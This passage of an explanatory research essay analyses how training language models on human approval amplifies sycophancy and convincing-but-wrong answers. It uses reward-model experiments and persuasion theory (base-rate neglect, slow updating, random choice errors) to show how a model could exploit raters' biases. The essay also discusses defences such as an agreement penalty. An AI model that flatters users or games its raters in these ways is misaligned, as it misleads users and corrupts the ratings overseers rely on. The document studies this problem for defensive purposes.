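A person who learned that many confident answers were wrong might become more sceptical. The reward model that stands in for raters is easier to exploit because it gives a confident answer the same score however common such answers become, until the developer retrains it on new ratings.

The reward model can also exaggerate a bias or add one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness or sycophancy. People judged 100 pairs for each feature. Answers with more of the feature were slightly less likely to win among the human judges (an average correlation of −0.12), but more likely to win under a strong reward model (+0.36). Across the five features, the models' choices differed from the human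 majority's in 39.4% of cases.

The data used to train these reward models contained some of the same biases. When only one of two answers used list formatting, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. But the reward models chose the sycophantic answer about as often as people did. A reward model may therefore reproduce people's preference for agreement at about its original strength, and that preference may grow only when training optimizes against the reward model. Language models used directly as judges, by contrast, chose the sycophantic answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

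If raters share a bias, even a reward model that fits their judgments perfectly will preserve it. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding by Zhang and colleagues that annotators tend to prefer typical-sounding text even when the answers are equally correct.

The reward model makes some rater biases harder to exploit. Its only inputs are the prompt and the answer, so it can't respond to a rater's mood or private opinions. If half the raters lean one way on a political question and half the other, their leanings can cancel out in the score. Raters' preference for answers that agree with the user doesn't cancel out, because the user's opinion is often in the prompt, where the reward model can use it.

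### A model that does not know the truth

A sender's ignorance limits what it can gain from a rater who knows the policy. If the model in the running example could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones, it could not make the right ones look more convincing. Every answer would have a 30% chance of being right, whatever it looked like, and a Bayesian rater who knew the policy would reject them all.

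A model can win approval without knowing which answers are right if the rater approves whatever looks convincing, because it can write every answer in a convincing style. Agreeing with the user takes even less knowledge, since the model only has to detect the opinion in the prompt. In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the bot did not know the right answer either.

### How 62% becomes 95%

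The drift penalty makes exploitation harder, but how much harder depends on the optimization strength k. Suppose that raters compare an answer that agrees with the user's false belief to one that corrects it. The answers are otherwise equally good, and raters prefer the agreeing one 62% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula turns this preference into a reward gap of ln(0.62/0.38), or 0.49. If the model starts out agreeing half the time, then after training

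share of agreeing answers = 0.62^k / (0.62^k + 0.38^k)

At k = 1, the model agrees 62% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. It agrees about 73% of the time at k = 2 and 95% at k = 6. The ratings are the same at every k, but at higher values the penalty on drift weighs less than the reward for agreeing.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, prove a general version of this result for two outcomes. They report that developers typically give the drift penalty a weight between 0.01 and 0.1, which corresponds to k between 10 and 100. If training reached the exact solution, the model in the example would agree more than 99% of the time at k = 10.

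The same magnification can help when raters lean towards the truth. If 62% of them preferred the correction, the model would give it 95% of the time at k = 6. Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in one widely used dataset. Much of this disagreement is probably random error, they say, and overweighting the majority helps to remove it. To control the magnification, they split the drift penalty into two parts, one that rewards varied answers and one that keeps the model near its starting behaviour. With the right weight on variety, the model in the example would agree 62% of the time, so training would preserve the raters' bias without enlarging it.

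The effect also depends on where the model starts.

| Agreement before training | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 6 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 62% | 73% | 95% | 99% |
| 10% | 15% | 23% | 68% | 94% |
| 1% | 1.6% | 2.6% | 16% | 57% |
| 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.3% |

A model that is almost certain of the correct answer seldom agrees with the false one, so training has few agreeing answers to reinforce. At k = 2, agreement rises by 23 percentage points if the model initially agrees 50% of the time, but by less than 2 points if it initially agrees 1% of the time. This protection weakens as k grows, because the odds of agreement keep multiplying. Under strong optimization, only a model that starts out extremely certain stays near its original behaviour.

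### The covariance theorem

In the example, all agreeing answers had the same reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out what happens when rewards vary from answer to answer. Let g be any measurable feature of an answer, such as its length or whether it agrees with the user. For the exact solution to the training problem, they prove that

change in average g = Cov(g, exp(k × reward)) / average of exp(k × reward)

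The covariance and both averages are taken over the starting model's answers to a given prompt. If answers with more of the feature tend to have a higher exp(k × reward), the covariance is positive and training increases the feature, whether or not the developer wanted it.

For a yes-or-no feature such as agreement, let p be the share of agreeing answers before training. Let M₁ be the average of exp(k × reward) among agreeing answers, M₀ the average among correcting answers, and M the average over both. Then

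change in the share of agreeing answers = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / M

Certainty protects a model because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks as p approaches 0% or 100%. It is 0.25 when p is 50%, but only about 0.01 when p is 1%.

If k is small, the exponential is nearly a straight line and the change is approximately

k × p(1 − p) × (mean reward of agreeing answers − mean reward of correcting answers)

Under weak optimization, agreement on a prompt rises if answers that agree have a higher average reward than answers that don't. Shapira and colleagues call this the mean-gap condition. Over a set of prompts, agreement rises if the covariance between agreement and reward, averaged across the prompts, is positive.

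### From the raters' choices to the reward gap

The reward gap comes from comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correcting one, because only these show which kind raters prefer. For each such pair, Shapira and colleagues take the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer, then average over all the pairs. If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters exactly and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, this average equals the mean reward gap. In the 62% example, both are 0.49.

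Agreeing answers can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower mean reward. Suppose that four in five agreeing answers are harmless and beat a correction 70% of the time, while the rest are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 56% of mixed pairs, but its average log-odds of winning are −0.24, because the absurd answers' large negative log-odds outweigh the harmless answers' small positive ones.

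The mean-gap condition therefore predicts that training will reduce agreement. At k = 0.1, agreement falls slightly, from 50% to 49.9%. At k = 1, however, it rises to 65%, because the exponential gives more weight to high-reward harmless answers than to low-reward absurd ones. Shapira and colleagues show with a different example that the direction can reverse as k grows. Since developers often use k of 10 or more, the average reward can be a poor predictor of training's effect, and the highest-scoring answers matter more.

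Real raters do not follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. Suppose that every true and predicted probability on mixed pairs lies between δ and 1 − δ, and let ε be the average error of the reward model's predictions. Shapira and colleagues prove that

mean reward gap ≥ average log-odds − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

If the average log-odds are 0.49 and all probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, agreeing answers must have the higher mean reward as long as the average error is below 4.4 percentage points. With a larger error, they can have the lower mean reward. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the average log-odds are 0.32 but the fitted reward gap is −0.07.

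They also suggest, but do not test, that the bias may be stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may share the mistaken belief.

### Best-of-N selection

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the language model. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers to a prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest reward. Shapira and colleagues prove an exact result for this method:

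change in average g = N × Cov(g, U^(N − 1))

An answer's reward quantile, U, is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher. As N grows, U^(N − 1) becomes negligible except for answers near the top, so selection makes the features that the highest-scoring answers share more common.

Only the ranking of rewards matters here. If every agreeing answer scored slightly higher than every correcting one, and the model wrote both equally often, the chosen answer would be a correction only if all N answers were corrections. The chosen answer would agree 75% of the time with N = 2 and 94% of the time with N = 4, whether raters preferred agreement 62% of the time or 51%. In practice, answers also differ in other qualities, so a small reward for agreement will often not decide the ranking.

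### The experiments

Shapira and colleagues measured how often public reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They used factual questions from an existing sycophancy test, in versions where the user pressures the model. The user either suggests a wrong answer but admits being unsure, or challenges the model's first answer and asks if it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate. Three reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the answers.

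On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had a higher average reward than the corrective ones. This share was similar for all three reward models, and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer. On the remaining prompts, the corrective answers had the higher average reward.

Shapira and colleagues then applied best-of-N selection to answers from a separate model that was not instructed to agree or to correct. As N grew, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on prompts where it favoured correction. A version of this model trained further by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the original over the full set of prompts.

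Instructions to support the user may have made answers warmer and less hedged as well as more agreeable, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Some of the reward gap could therefore reflect a preference for an encouraging style. The best-of-N test is stronger evidence because the gap predicted the direction of change in answers written without those instructions. The reward models were small and public, so the 30% to 40% figure may not apply to the larger private ones that companies use.

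### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose changing the reward so that training cannot increase sycophancy. Of all the policies that agree with a false belief no more often than the starting model did, they look for the one closest to the ordinary result of training, as measured by KL divergence. They prove that there is exactly one, and that a developer can reach it by subtracting a penalty from the reward of every agreeing answer to a prompt that contains a false belief:

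penalty = (1/k) × ln(M₁ / M₀), or zero if this is negative

In the 62% example, a penalty of 0.49 cancels the reward gap at every k and leaves agreement at 50%. When rewards vary among agreeing answers, the right penalty depends on k. In the example with harmless and absurd answers, it is 0.63 at k = 1 and 0.82 at k = 10. A developer who set the penalty at 0.63 and then trained with k = 10 would still get agreement 88% of the time.

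A separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs, which keeps average agreement from rising but allows agreement to rise on some prompts. They did not test either version in training. They cite Papadatos and Freedman (2024), who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward.

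The penalty requires the developer to know which prompts contain false beliefs, since applying it to every prompt would also discourage agreement with users who are right. The developer also needs a reliable detector of agreement. An answer can support a false belief by leaving out information, and if the detector misses such answers, training will make them more common. Even with a perfect detector, the penalty only prevents an increase, so a model that agreed with 30% of false beliefs before training could still agree with 30% afterwards.

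## Persuading someone who misuses probabilities

The rater in the running example reasons perfectly and still approves 60 answers in 100, half of which are wrong. De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, study a receiver who makes mistakes with probabilities. The sender still chooses a signalling scheme and the receiver knows it, but she no longer updates by Bayes' rule. Their results cover a large class of mistakes. Some make persuasion easier, some harder, and many can do either, depending on what the sender wants. The proofs and examples described here are in their 2020 draft.

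### The distortion function

Suppose that, under the model's policy, a convincing answer has probability q of being right. A Bayesian rater who knows the policy assigns it probability q. A biased rater instead assigns it probability D(q), where D is the distortion function. For example, if the rater is 50% confident whenever the correct figure is 40%, then D(0.4) = 0.5. D may also depend on the prior, but the message can affect the biased rater's belief only through q.

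De Clippel and Zhang prove that an updating rule has a distortion function exactly when any two messages with the same likelihood ratios lead to the same belief. For example, a message that accompanies all right answers and half of the wrong ones must have the same effect as one that accompanies 20% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, because both are twice as likely when the answer is right. The messages' wording, their frequency and the other messages the rater might have seen must make no difference.

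Many familiar mistakes pass the test. They include moving only part of the way to the Bayesian posterior (the linear model of slow updating), giving too much weight to small probabilities when making a choice, and adjusting a belief towards one that is more comfortable to hold. Other mistakes fail it:

- A rater who stops paying attention when there are too many possible messages reacts to the whole scheme and not just to the message received.
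- A rater who reads a report section by section, draws a separate conclusion from each and averages them can reach different beliefs from equally strong evidence. The same is true of correlation neglect, which means treating related pieces of evidence as independent.
- In Rabin and Schrag's model of confirmation bias, the receiver sometimes misreads a message, so one message can lead to two different beliefs.

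### Why concavification still works

The sender's only constraint is still that the Bayesian posteriors average to the prior, because this depends on how often answers of each appearance are right and not on what the rater believes. The bias changes only the action that follows. If v is the sender's payoff from the receiver's belief, the best that the sender can do from a prior p is

V(p) = max Σ τ(q) v(D(q)), subject to Σ τ(q) q = p

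The sender stretches the string over the graph of v(D(q)) instead of v(q). If the sender's payoff also depends on the truth, the sender uses the receiver's distorted belief to predict her action and the correct belief q to value it. In either case, if a best scheme exists, the sender needs no more messages than there are states.

In the running example, the rater's bias moves the step in the graph. If the rater reaches 50% confidence when the true probability is 40%, the step is at 0.4, and the string from the origin to the top of the step has a height of 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75 at the prior of 0.3. The approval rate is therefore the prior divided by the true probability at which the rater starts to approve, up to a maximum of 100%.

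### Grether's rule and its four biases

Economists often describe mistakes in updating with a rule that David Grether proposed in 1980. With two states, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the message if the answer is right divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. Grether's rule raises each factor to a power:

odds after the message = (prior odds)^a × (likelihood ratio)^b

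Bayes' rule is the case a = 1 and b = 1. If the prior exponent a is below 1, the receiver gives the prior too little weight, which is base-rate neglect. If it is above 1, she gives the prior too much weight. If the evidence exponent b is above 1, she overreacts to the message, and if it is below 1, she underreacts. The rule has a distortion function:

odds of D(q) = (prior odds)^(a − b) × (odds of q)^b

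In the running example, the prior odds are 30 to 70, or 0.43. If all right answers and a share x of wrong answers look convincing, the likelihood ratio of a convincing answer is 1/x. A Bayesian rater approves as long as the posterior odds, 0.43/x, are at least 1, so at most 30 wrong answers can look convincing. A rater with a = 0.5 starts from the square root of the prior odds, 0.65. The model can then make 65% of its wrong answers look convincing, or about 46 of the 70. Approval rises from 60% to about 76%, and about 60% of the approved answers are wrong.

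| Bias | a | b | Approvals per 100 answers | False approvals | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Base-rate neglect | 0.5 | 1 | 76 | 46 | 54 |
| Too much weight on the prior | 1.5 | 1 | 50 | 20 | 80 |
| Overreaction to evidence | 1 | 2 | 76 | 46 | 54 |
| Underreaction to evidence | 1 | 0.5 | 43 | 13 | 87 |

Base-rate neglect thus accounts for 16 of the 76 approvals. It also leaves the rater with 54 correct verdicts, fewer than the 70 they would reach with no information. Having information cannot leave a Bayesian worse off in this way.

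Two of the biases make the rater more accurate. A rater who underreacts to evidence needs stronger evidence before approving, so the model has to let most of its wrong answers look flawed. The improvement depends on the model adapting to the rater. All five raters would judge every answer correctly under the honest policy, which reveals everything.

Neglecting the base rate and overreacting to evidence have the same effect in the table because the rater approves at 50% confidence, where only the ratio of a to b matters. At a threshold of 90%, a Bayesian would approve 33 answers, a rater with a = 0.5 would approve 35, and a rater with b = 2 would approve 45, a third of them wrong. Asking raters to be very sure before they approve would therefore limit the effect of base-rate neglect much more than that of overreaction.

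### When base-rate neglect helps the model

Base-rate neglect pulls a rater's starting point towards even odds. This raises the model's approval rate when most of its answers are wrong and lowers it when most are right. Suppose that 70% of answers are right and the rater approves an answer at 90% confidence. A Bayesian would approve 78% of answers, but a rater with a = 0.5 would approve only 75%, because they discount the model's good record. If raters neglect base rates, training on approval should therefore reward misleading answers most on the hardest prompts, though nobody appears to have tested this.

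The effect also depends on how many raters share the bias. De Clippel and Zhang show that a sender who doesn't know the receiver's updating rule can average the payoff graphs for the possible rules and concavify the result. Suppose half the raters neglect the base rate with a = 0.5, the other half are Bayesian, and the model can't tell who will read an answer. If 46 wrong answers look convincing, the Bayesians reject everything and the approval rate falls to 38%. If the model instead aims at the Bayesians, both groups approve 60% of answers. In this example, exploiting the bias increases approval only if more than 79% of raters have it. A minority of careful raters could thus protect the rest, provided they know the model's policy.

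Base-rate neglect also means that a message with no information in it can change the receiver's belief. If all answers look alike, a Bayesian stays at 30%, but a rater with a = 0.5 moves to 40%. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) shows that a sender can exploit this by persuading in several steps. At each step, the receiver treats her current belief as the new base rate and neglects part of it again, so empty messages push her towards 50%. In the running example, sending one empty message before the informative one raises approval from 76% to 87%, and sending four raises it to 98%. With enough steps, the sender can bring the probability of approval as close to 100% as they like.

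Kobayashi considers such extreme outcomes unnatural in some settings and suggests limiting the number of steps or using a different rule. If a = 1, splitting the message gives the sender no advantage, however strongly the receiver over- or underreacts to evidence. Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, point out that concavification fails for sequences of messages, because two sequences that would give a Bayesian the same posterior can leave a biased receiver with different beliefs.

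When a model is trained on ratings, padding could win approval, especially in long conversations that raters judge turn by turn. This prediction assumes that raters update separately on each piece of text and neglect the base rate each time, which no experiment has established.

### Why no bias suits every sender

A receiver's mistakes can help or hurt a sender. De Clippel and Zhang give two extreme cases. The best possible receiver is totally gullible and adopts whatever belief the message suggests. The worst never updates, because no message can change her action. In the running example, a rater who never updates rejects everything, so training on her ratings could not teach the model to exploit her, or teach it anything else.

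Most biases fall between these extremes. A distortion function is invertible if different Bayesian posteriors always lead to different distorted beliefs. Grether's rule is invertible, but never updating is not, because it turns every posterior into the prior. De Clippel and Zhang prove that neither of two different invertible rules is better for the sender in every problem. Bayes' rule is invertible, so no invertible bias always helps or always hurts the sender.

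The proof constructs a problem in which the sender does better under the first rule than under the second. Because the rules differ, some piece of evidence leads to different beliefs under each. The proof uses a receiver who takes the sender's favourite action only at one exact belief. The true probability needed to produce that belief depends on the rule, and the sender gains from the action at the probability needed under the first rule but loses at the one needed under the second. Such a problem may be artificial, so the theorem does not mean that a bias is equally likely to help or hurt in practice.

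The bias that helps a model seeking approval can hinder one seeking rejection. Suppose we change the running example so that the model is rewarded when the rater rejects an answer, as a model trained to criticise answers might be. The rater rejects an answer only if they judge the chance that it is right to be 20% or less. The model can then get a Bayesian rater to reject 87.5% of answers, but a rater with a = 0.5 to reject only 81.5%.

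A sender can also gain from a receiver's caution. In an example by de Clippel and Zhang, a manager decides whether to launch a venture and whether to put Abe or Bob in charge. The venture is equally likely to be good or bad. Abe gains 1 from leading a good venture and loses 2 from leading a bad one, and he also chooses what information the manager gets. The manager prefers Bob if she is more than 80% confident that the venture is good. Abe therefore has to keep her confidence at 80%, which means he will lead some bad ventures, and his expected payoff is 0.25.

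If the manager moves only nine tenths of the way to the Bayesian posterior, evidence from Abe that justifies 83% confidence will leave her only 80% confident. He leads fewer bad ventures, and his expected payoff rises to 0.30. This can happen only because Abe cares whether the venture is good. A model rewarded only for approval has no similar incentive to be right, but it might have one if the developer also checked some of its answers and penalised errors. Nobody has tested whether cautious raters would help such a model.

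### A bias that protects the receiver

De Clippel and Zhang also ask when a bias benefits the person who has it. In their example, a firm decides what to reveal about a product, and a customer decides whether to buy it. The product's value to her lies between 0 and 1, and she has an alternative whose value she knows. Her bias pulls her belief about the product towards a fixed opinion. The firm does best by revealing only whether the value is above a cutoff, which it sets as low as it can while still persuading her to buy.

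Suppose that all values between 0 and 1 are equally likely and that the alternative is worth 0.6. If the customer is Bayesian, the firm sets the cutoff at 0.2. She buys 80% of the time, and the products she buys are worth 0.6 on average, so she gains nothing from being able to buy. Now suppose that her belief is pulled a quarter of the way towards thinking the product is worthless. The firm must raise the cutoff to 0.6, so she buys exactly when the product is worth more than the alternative. Her average payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.68, the highest possible. If the pull is above 40%, nothing can persuade her to buy, and her payoff falls back to 0.60.

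A bias in favour of the product has the opposite effect, since it lets the firm lower its cutoff. In training, moderately suspicious raters should therefore push a model towards more reliable answers, while raters who like the developer or the model's style should let it become less reliable. Suspicion helps only if the model adapts to these raters. If the answers are fixed, suspicion only makes the rater wrongly reject some good ones. Nobody appears to have trained models on the ratings of suspicious and trusting people and compared the results.

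### Raters with outdated expectations

A rater can reason perfectly from a wrong starting point. Alonso and Câmara (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, study a sender and a receiver who both use Bayes' rule and agree on how likely each message is in each state, but who start from different priors. They show that the receiver's posterior follows from the sender's without any knowledge of the message:

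receiver's posterior for a state ∝ sender's posterior × (receiver's prior / sender's prior)

This is a distortion function, so concavification applies here too. It describes a rater whose expectations come from an older model or from easier prompts. The actual share of right answers takes the place of the sender's prior, because it determines the rewards in training. The table shows the best persuasive policy when 30% of answers are right and the rater assumes a different share.

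| Share of right answers that the rater assumes | Approvals per 100 answers | False approvals | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37.8 | 7.8 | 92.2 |
| 20% | 47.5 | 17.5 | 82.5 |
| 30% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 40% | 76.7 | 46.7 | 53.3 |
| 50% | 100 | 70 | 30 |

A rater would struggle to notice the mistake from the answers alone. A rater who assumes that 40% of answers are right, and knows that the model makes two thirds of its wrong answers look convincing, expects 80 convincing answers in 100, while the actual number is about 77.

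This rater behaves almost exactly like the rater with a = 0.5, who acts as if 39.6% of answers were right. One could tell them apart by changing the share of right answers, as long as the rater with outdated expectations isn't told. If only 10% of answers were right, the rater with a = 0.5, who knows the new rate but gives it too little weight, would act as if 25% were right and approve 40% of answers, while a rater with a fixed expectation of 39.6% would approve 69%. Telling raters the model's current accuracy should correct an outdated expectation, but a rater who neglects base rates would also give that figure too little weight.

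Outdated expectations also weaken a possible defence against persuasion, which is to have raters score each answer by how likely they think it is to be right. With this scoring, a model can't gain by misleading a Bayesian rater who has the right prior. But if the rater assumes that 40% of answers are right when only 30% are, a model that reveals everything scores 30% on average, while one whose answers all look alike scores 40%, so the best policy is to reveal nothing. If the rater assumes 20% instead, revealing nothing scores only 20%, so honesty is best.

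With three or more states, the sender can do even better. Alonso and Câmara describe a politician who wants a bureaucrat to work hard on a project. The project's benefit is 1, 1.5 or 2, and the bureaucrat's effort equals the benefit he expects.

| Benefit | Politician's prior | Bureaucrat's prior |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 10% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 40% |
| 2 | 5% | 50% |

The bureaucrat expects a benefit of 1.7, and the politician expects only 1.1. The politician can still gain from a test that reveals only whether the benefit is 1.5. If it isn't, the bureaucrat's expectation, and with it his effort, rises to 1.83, because he thinks 2 is much more likely than 1. If it is, his effort falls to 1.5. The politician gives the first result a 90% chance, against the bureaucrat's 60%, and so expects an average effort of 1.8, compared with 1.7 without the test.

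Alonso and Câmara consider a receiver whose action equals the value she expects and a sender who always cares about that action. They prove that with three or more states, the sender gains from persuasion for almost every pair of priors. A rater who gives graded scores acts much like this receiver. A model trained on such scores could therefore gain by ruling out middling possibilities and leaving the rater too optimistic about the rest, though nobody has tested this prediction.

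### When reasons persuade better than a recommendation

With a Bayesian receiver, a sender can replace all its messages with recommendations and do just as well. If two messages both lead a judge to convict, a single message recommending conviction has the same effect. This is a version of the revelation principle. It holds because the belief after the combined message is a weighted average of the beliefs after the two original messages. If conviction was best at both beliefs, it is also best at their average.

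De Clippel and Zhang show that the principle can fail for a biased receiver. Their example has three equally likely states, two actions and a receiver with a = 1 and b = 2, who squares the likelihood of each message. To see why, suppose that a rater with the same bias approves an answer when at least 75% confident that it is right. The answer is equally likely to be right because method A works, right because method B works, or wrong. The model reports "method A confirms this" in the first state and "method B confirms this" in the second. If the answer is wrong, it picks one of the two reports at random.

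After a report about method A, the likelihoods of the three states are 1, 0 and 0.5. A Bayesian gives the answer a 1/1.5, or 67%, probability of being right and rejects it. The biased rater squares the likelihoods, getting 1, 0 and 0.25, reaches 80% confidence and approves. The same happens with method B, so the model gets approval for every answer.

If the model replaces both reports with the recommendation "approve this", every answer comes with the same message, so the rater learns nothing, stays at 67% and rejects everything. To make the recommendation persuasive, the model would have to withhold it from some wrong answers, and its approval rate would then be at most 94%, compared with 100% when it gives reasons and 89% with a Bayesian rater. Reasons work better because each right answer always comes with one particular report, while the wrong answers are split between the two. Squaring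 the likelihoods exaggerates this difference, and combining the reports into one recommendation removes it.

The principle holds whenever the distortion function maps straight lines to straight lines, so combining messages produces a belief between the original ones. With three or more states, Grether's rule meets this condition only if b = 1, so base-rate neglect on its own does not break the principle. With two states, any distortion function that preserves the order of beliefs meets it. The running example has two states, so labelling answers as convincing or flawed loses nothing.

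If raters overreact to evidence, training on approval should favour specific and varied justifications, even for wrong answers. Showing raters only the model's overall recommendation would remove some of the model's advantage, but it would also hide reasons that a careful rater could check. Nobody has tested whether training produces such justifications because raters overreact, rather than because they like detail for other reasons.

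### Random errors of choice

A rater can also judge the evidence correctly and then make the wrong choice. *Rationality-Robust Information Design* (Feng, Ho and Tang, 2023) studies a receiver who updates by Bayes' rule but chooses with random error. In this model, called quantal response, the receiver usually picks the better action, and mistakes become less likely as the difference between the actions' payoffs grows. Error in the Bradley-Terry formula has the same form, so standard reward modelling already assumes this kind of mistake.

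Suppose that a rater with correct belief q approves with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−10 × (q − 0.5)))

This rater approves half the time at 50% confidence, 73% of the time at 60%, and 88% at 70%. The model's payoff now follows a smooth S-shaped curve instead of jumping at 50%. Bringing the rater to just 50% confidence no longer guarantees approval, so the model does better by being more reliable. Its best policy makes only 14 of the 70 wrong answers look convincing, compared with 30 for a rater who never makes random errors. The approval rate falls from 60% to 38%, and correct verdicts rise from 70 to 83.

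Feng and colleagues prove that whenever the sender cares only about the receiver's action, the best scheme reveals more as the receiver's choices become more random. This scheme combines the states most favourable to the sender into one message and reveals the others truthfully. A scheme that only recommends actions can do worse by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of states. The reason for revealing more differs from that in de Clippel and Zhang's example. A receiver who chooses at random still sometimes takes the sender's preferred action after bad news, so the sender gains from keeping moderately bad news separate from very bad news.

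A sender who doesn't know how error-prone the receiver is can use the best such scheme for a perfectly rational receiver and still get at least half of the highest possible payoff. There is no such guarantee if the sender's payoff also depends on the state.

In the running example, raters' random errors in choosing thus make an approval-seeking model more honest, whereas base-rate neglect makes it less honest. A developer who treated base-rate neglect as random error would underestimate the number of false approvals. If raters chose more carefully and the model adapted, false approvals could even increase. Nobody has tested this prediction on human ratings.

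Real people probably make both kinds of mistake. In *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, Tang and Ho (2021) asked 400 online workers to make a decision after seeing a message from a signalling scheme. A model with distorted beliefs and random errors of choice explained their decisions better than the standard model of a perfectly rational Bayesian, and it led to a more effective scheme. This is direct evidence that a sender can gain by allowing for people's mistakes. However, Tang and Ho designed the scheme themselves, for a simple problem with two states and two actions. Nobody appears to have estimated a and b for people who rate AI answers, or tested whether ordinary training on their approval produces the policies predicted from these exponents.

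## Anchoring and slow updating

Psychologists and economists use the word anchoring for two different tendencies, which can have opposite effects on a rater.

Anchoring goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's 1974 paper on judgment under uncertainty. The anchor is a number or draft that a person sees before making an estimate. In a typical experiment, people see a figure that is clearly too high or too low and then estimate something like the length of the Mississippi. Their estimates lean towards the figure, even though it contains no information about the river.

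In slow updating, the anchor is the person's own earlier belief. People revise their beliefs in the direction that Bayes' rule requires, but not far enough. Ward Edwards described this tendency in 1968 under the name conservatism.

The formal models of persuasion capture conservatism but not the first kind of anchoring. In anchoring experiments, an irrelevant number in a message changes the receiver's belief, which can't happen under a distortion function.

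### The linear model

The simplest model of conservatism takes a weighted average:

belief after a message = (1 − w) × prior + w × Bayesian posterior

The evidence weight w is 1 for a Bayesian and 0 for someone who ignores the message. Pan and colleagues cite Tang and Ho's experiment with online workers as evidence that this rule roughly describes how people respond to a signalling scheme.

In the running example, a rater with w = 0.7 approves if 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7q is at least 0.5, where q is the true probability that a convincing answer is right. This requires q to be at least 58.6%. In general,

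true probability needed for approval = prior + (threshold − prior) / w

The approval rate under the best single-message scheme is the prior divided by this number.

| w | True probability needed | Approvals per 100 answers | False approvals | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| 0.7 | 58.6% | 51.2 | 21.2 | 78.8 |
| 0.5 | 70% | 42.9 | 12.9 | 87.1 |
| 0.3 | 96.7% | 31.0 | 1.0 | 99.0 |
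| 0.25 | over 100% | 0 | 0 | 70 |

With w = 0.7, about 41% of approved answers are wrong, compared with 50% for a Bayesian. The bias partly protects the rater, as underreaction does under Grether's rule. The protection grows as w falls, until w reaches 0.2/0.7, or about 0.29. Below that, even proof that an answer is right leaves the rater less than 50% confident, so after any single message the rater rejects every answer, including the right ones.

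A rater who requires more confidence reaches this point sooner. If the rater approves only at 90% confidence, no single message can succeed unless w is at least 0.86. There is no such limit under Grether's rule, because conclusive evidence makes the rater certain however small the evidence exponent is.

A few slow updaters can also protect Bayesian raters if the model can't tell the two groups apart. With w = 0.7, a policy aimed at the slow updaters wins 51.2% approval from both groups. Once slow updaters make up more than about 15% of raters, this policy does better than one that persuades only the Bayesians.

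### Whether slow updating harms the receiver

Overreaction and base-rate neglect can leave a rater with fewer correct verdicts than she would reach with no information. Pan and colleagues prove that slow updating can't do this under the linear model when the sender uses a single message. If the message changes the rater's action, her belief has moved only part of the way towards the correct one, so the change is even better justified than she thinks. She may fail to act on good evidence, but then she does what she would have done without it.

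It's less clear whether a rater benefits when the model is adapted to her bias. In the running example, a model trained on Bayesian raters makes 30 wrong answers look convincing. A rater with w = 0.7 is only 44% confident in the convincing answers, so she rejects everything and gets 70 verdicts right. A model adapted to this rater has to make fewer wrong answers look convincing, and she gets 79 verdicts right.

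Pan and colleagues give an example with three possible actions in which the receiver may do better or worse when the sender knows her bias, depending on w. With w = 0.2, her expected payoff is 0.33 if the sender knows her bias and zero if the sender assumes she is Bayesian. With w = 1/3, it is 0.25 if the sender knows and 0.30 if the sender doesn't, because the sender then supplies stronger evidence than necessary.

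### What several messages change

With w = 0.25, one conclusive message raises the rater's belief in a right answer from 30% to 0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 47.5%. If the rater then treats 47.5% as the new prior, a second conclusive message raises it to about 61%. A model that proves each right answer once gets no approvals, but if it proves each one twice, it gets all 30 approved and the rater judges all 100 answers correctly.

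Repetition helps both sides here. Azrieli and Das show that if sender and receiver want the same thing, a sequence of messages helps exactly when no single message can achieve what full information would. They assume that the receiver never becomes completely certain, but that repeating conclusive evidence enough times brings her arbitrarily close to certainty. The linear model has both properties when w is strictly between 0 and 1.

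A sender with other interests can exploit the same properties. In a version of the prosecutor example with a 25% prior and w = 0.5, the best single investigation convicts a third of defendants. It clears the others completely, but the judge still gives each a 12.5% chance of guilt. The prosecutor can therefore order more tests, each with a small chance of wrongly indicating guilt. Occasionally a run of wrong results pushes the judge past 50%, and she convicts someone the first investigation proved innocent.

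In the running example, a second message adds few approvals. With w = 0.5, the best single message gets 42.9 approvals and leaves 57.1 wrong answers that the rater considers 15% likely to be right. A second message can make about 3% of these look convincing enough to approve, which adds 1.8 false approvals.

Azrieli and Das prove that a sender who wants one of two actions can gain from sequences in every such problem if and only if the updating rule also guarantees that the prior lies within the range of beliefs a scheme can produce. In the running example, no scheme can then make the rater more optimistic after every message. The linear model satisfies this condition too, because its distorted beliefs average to the prior.

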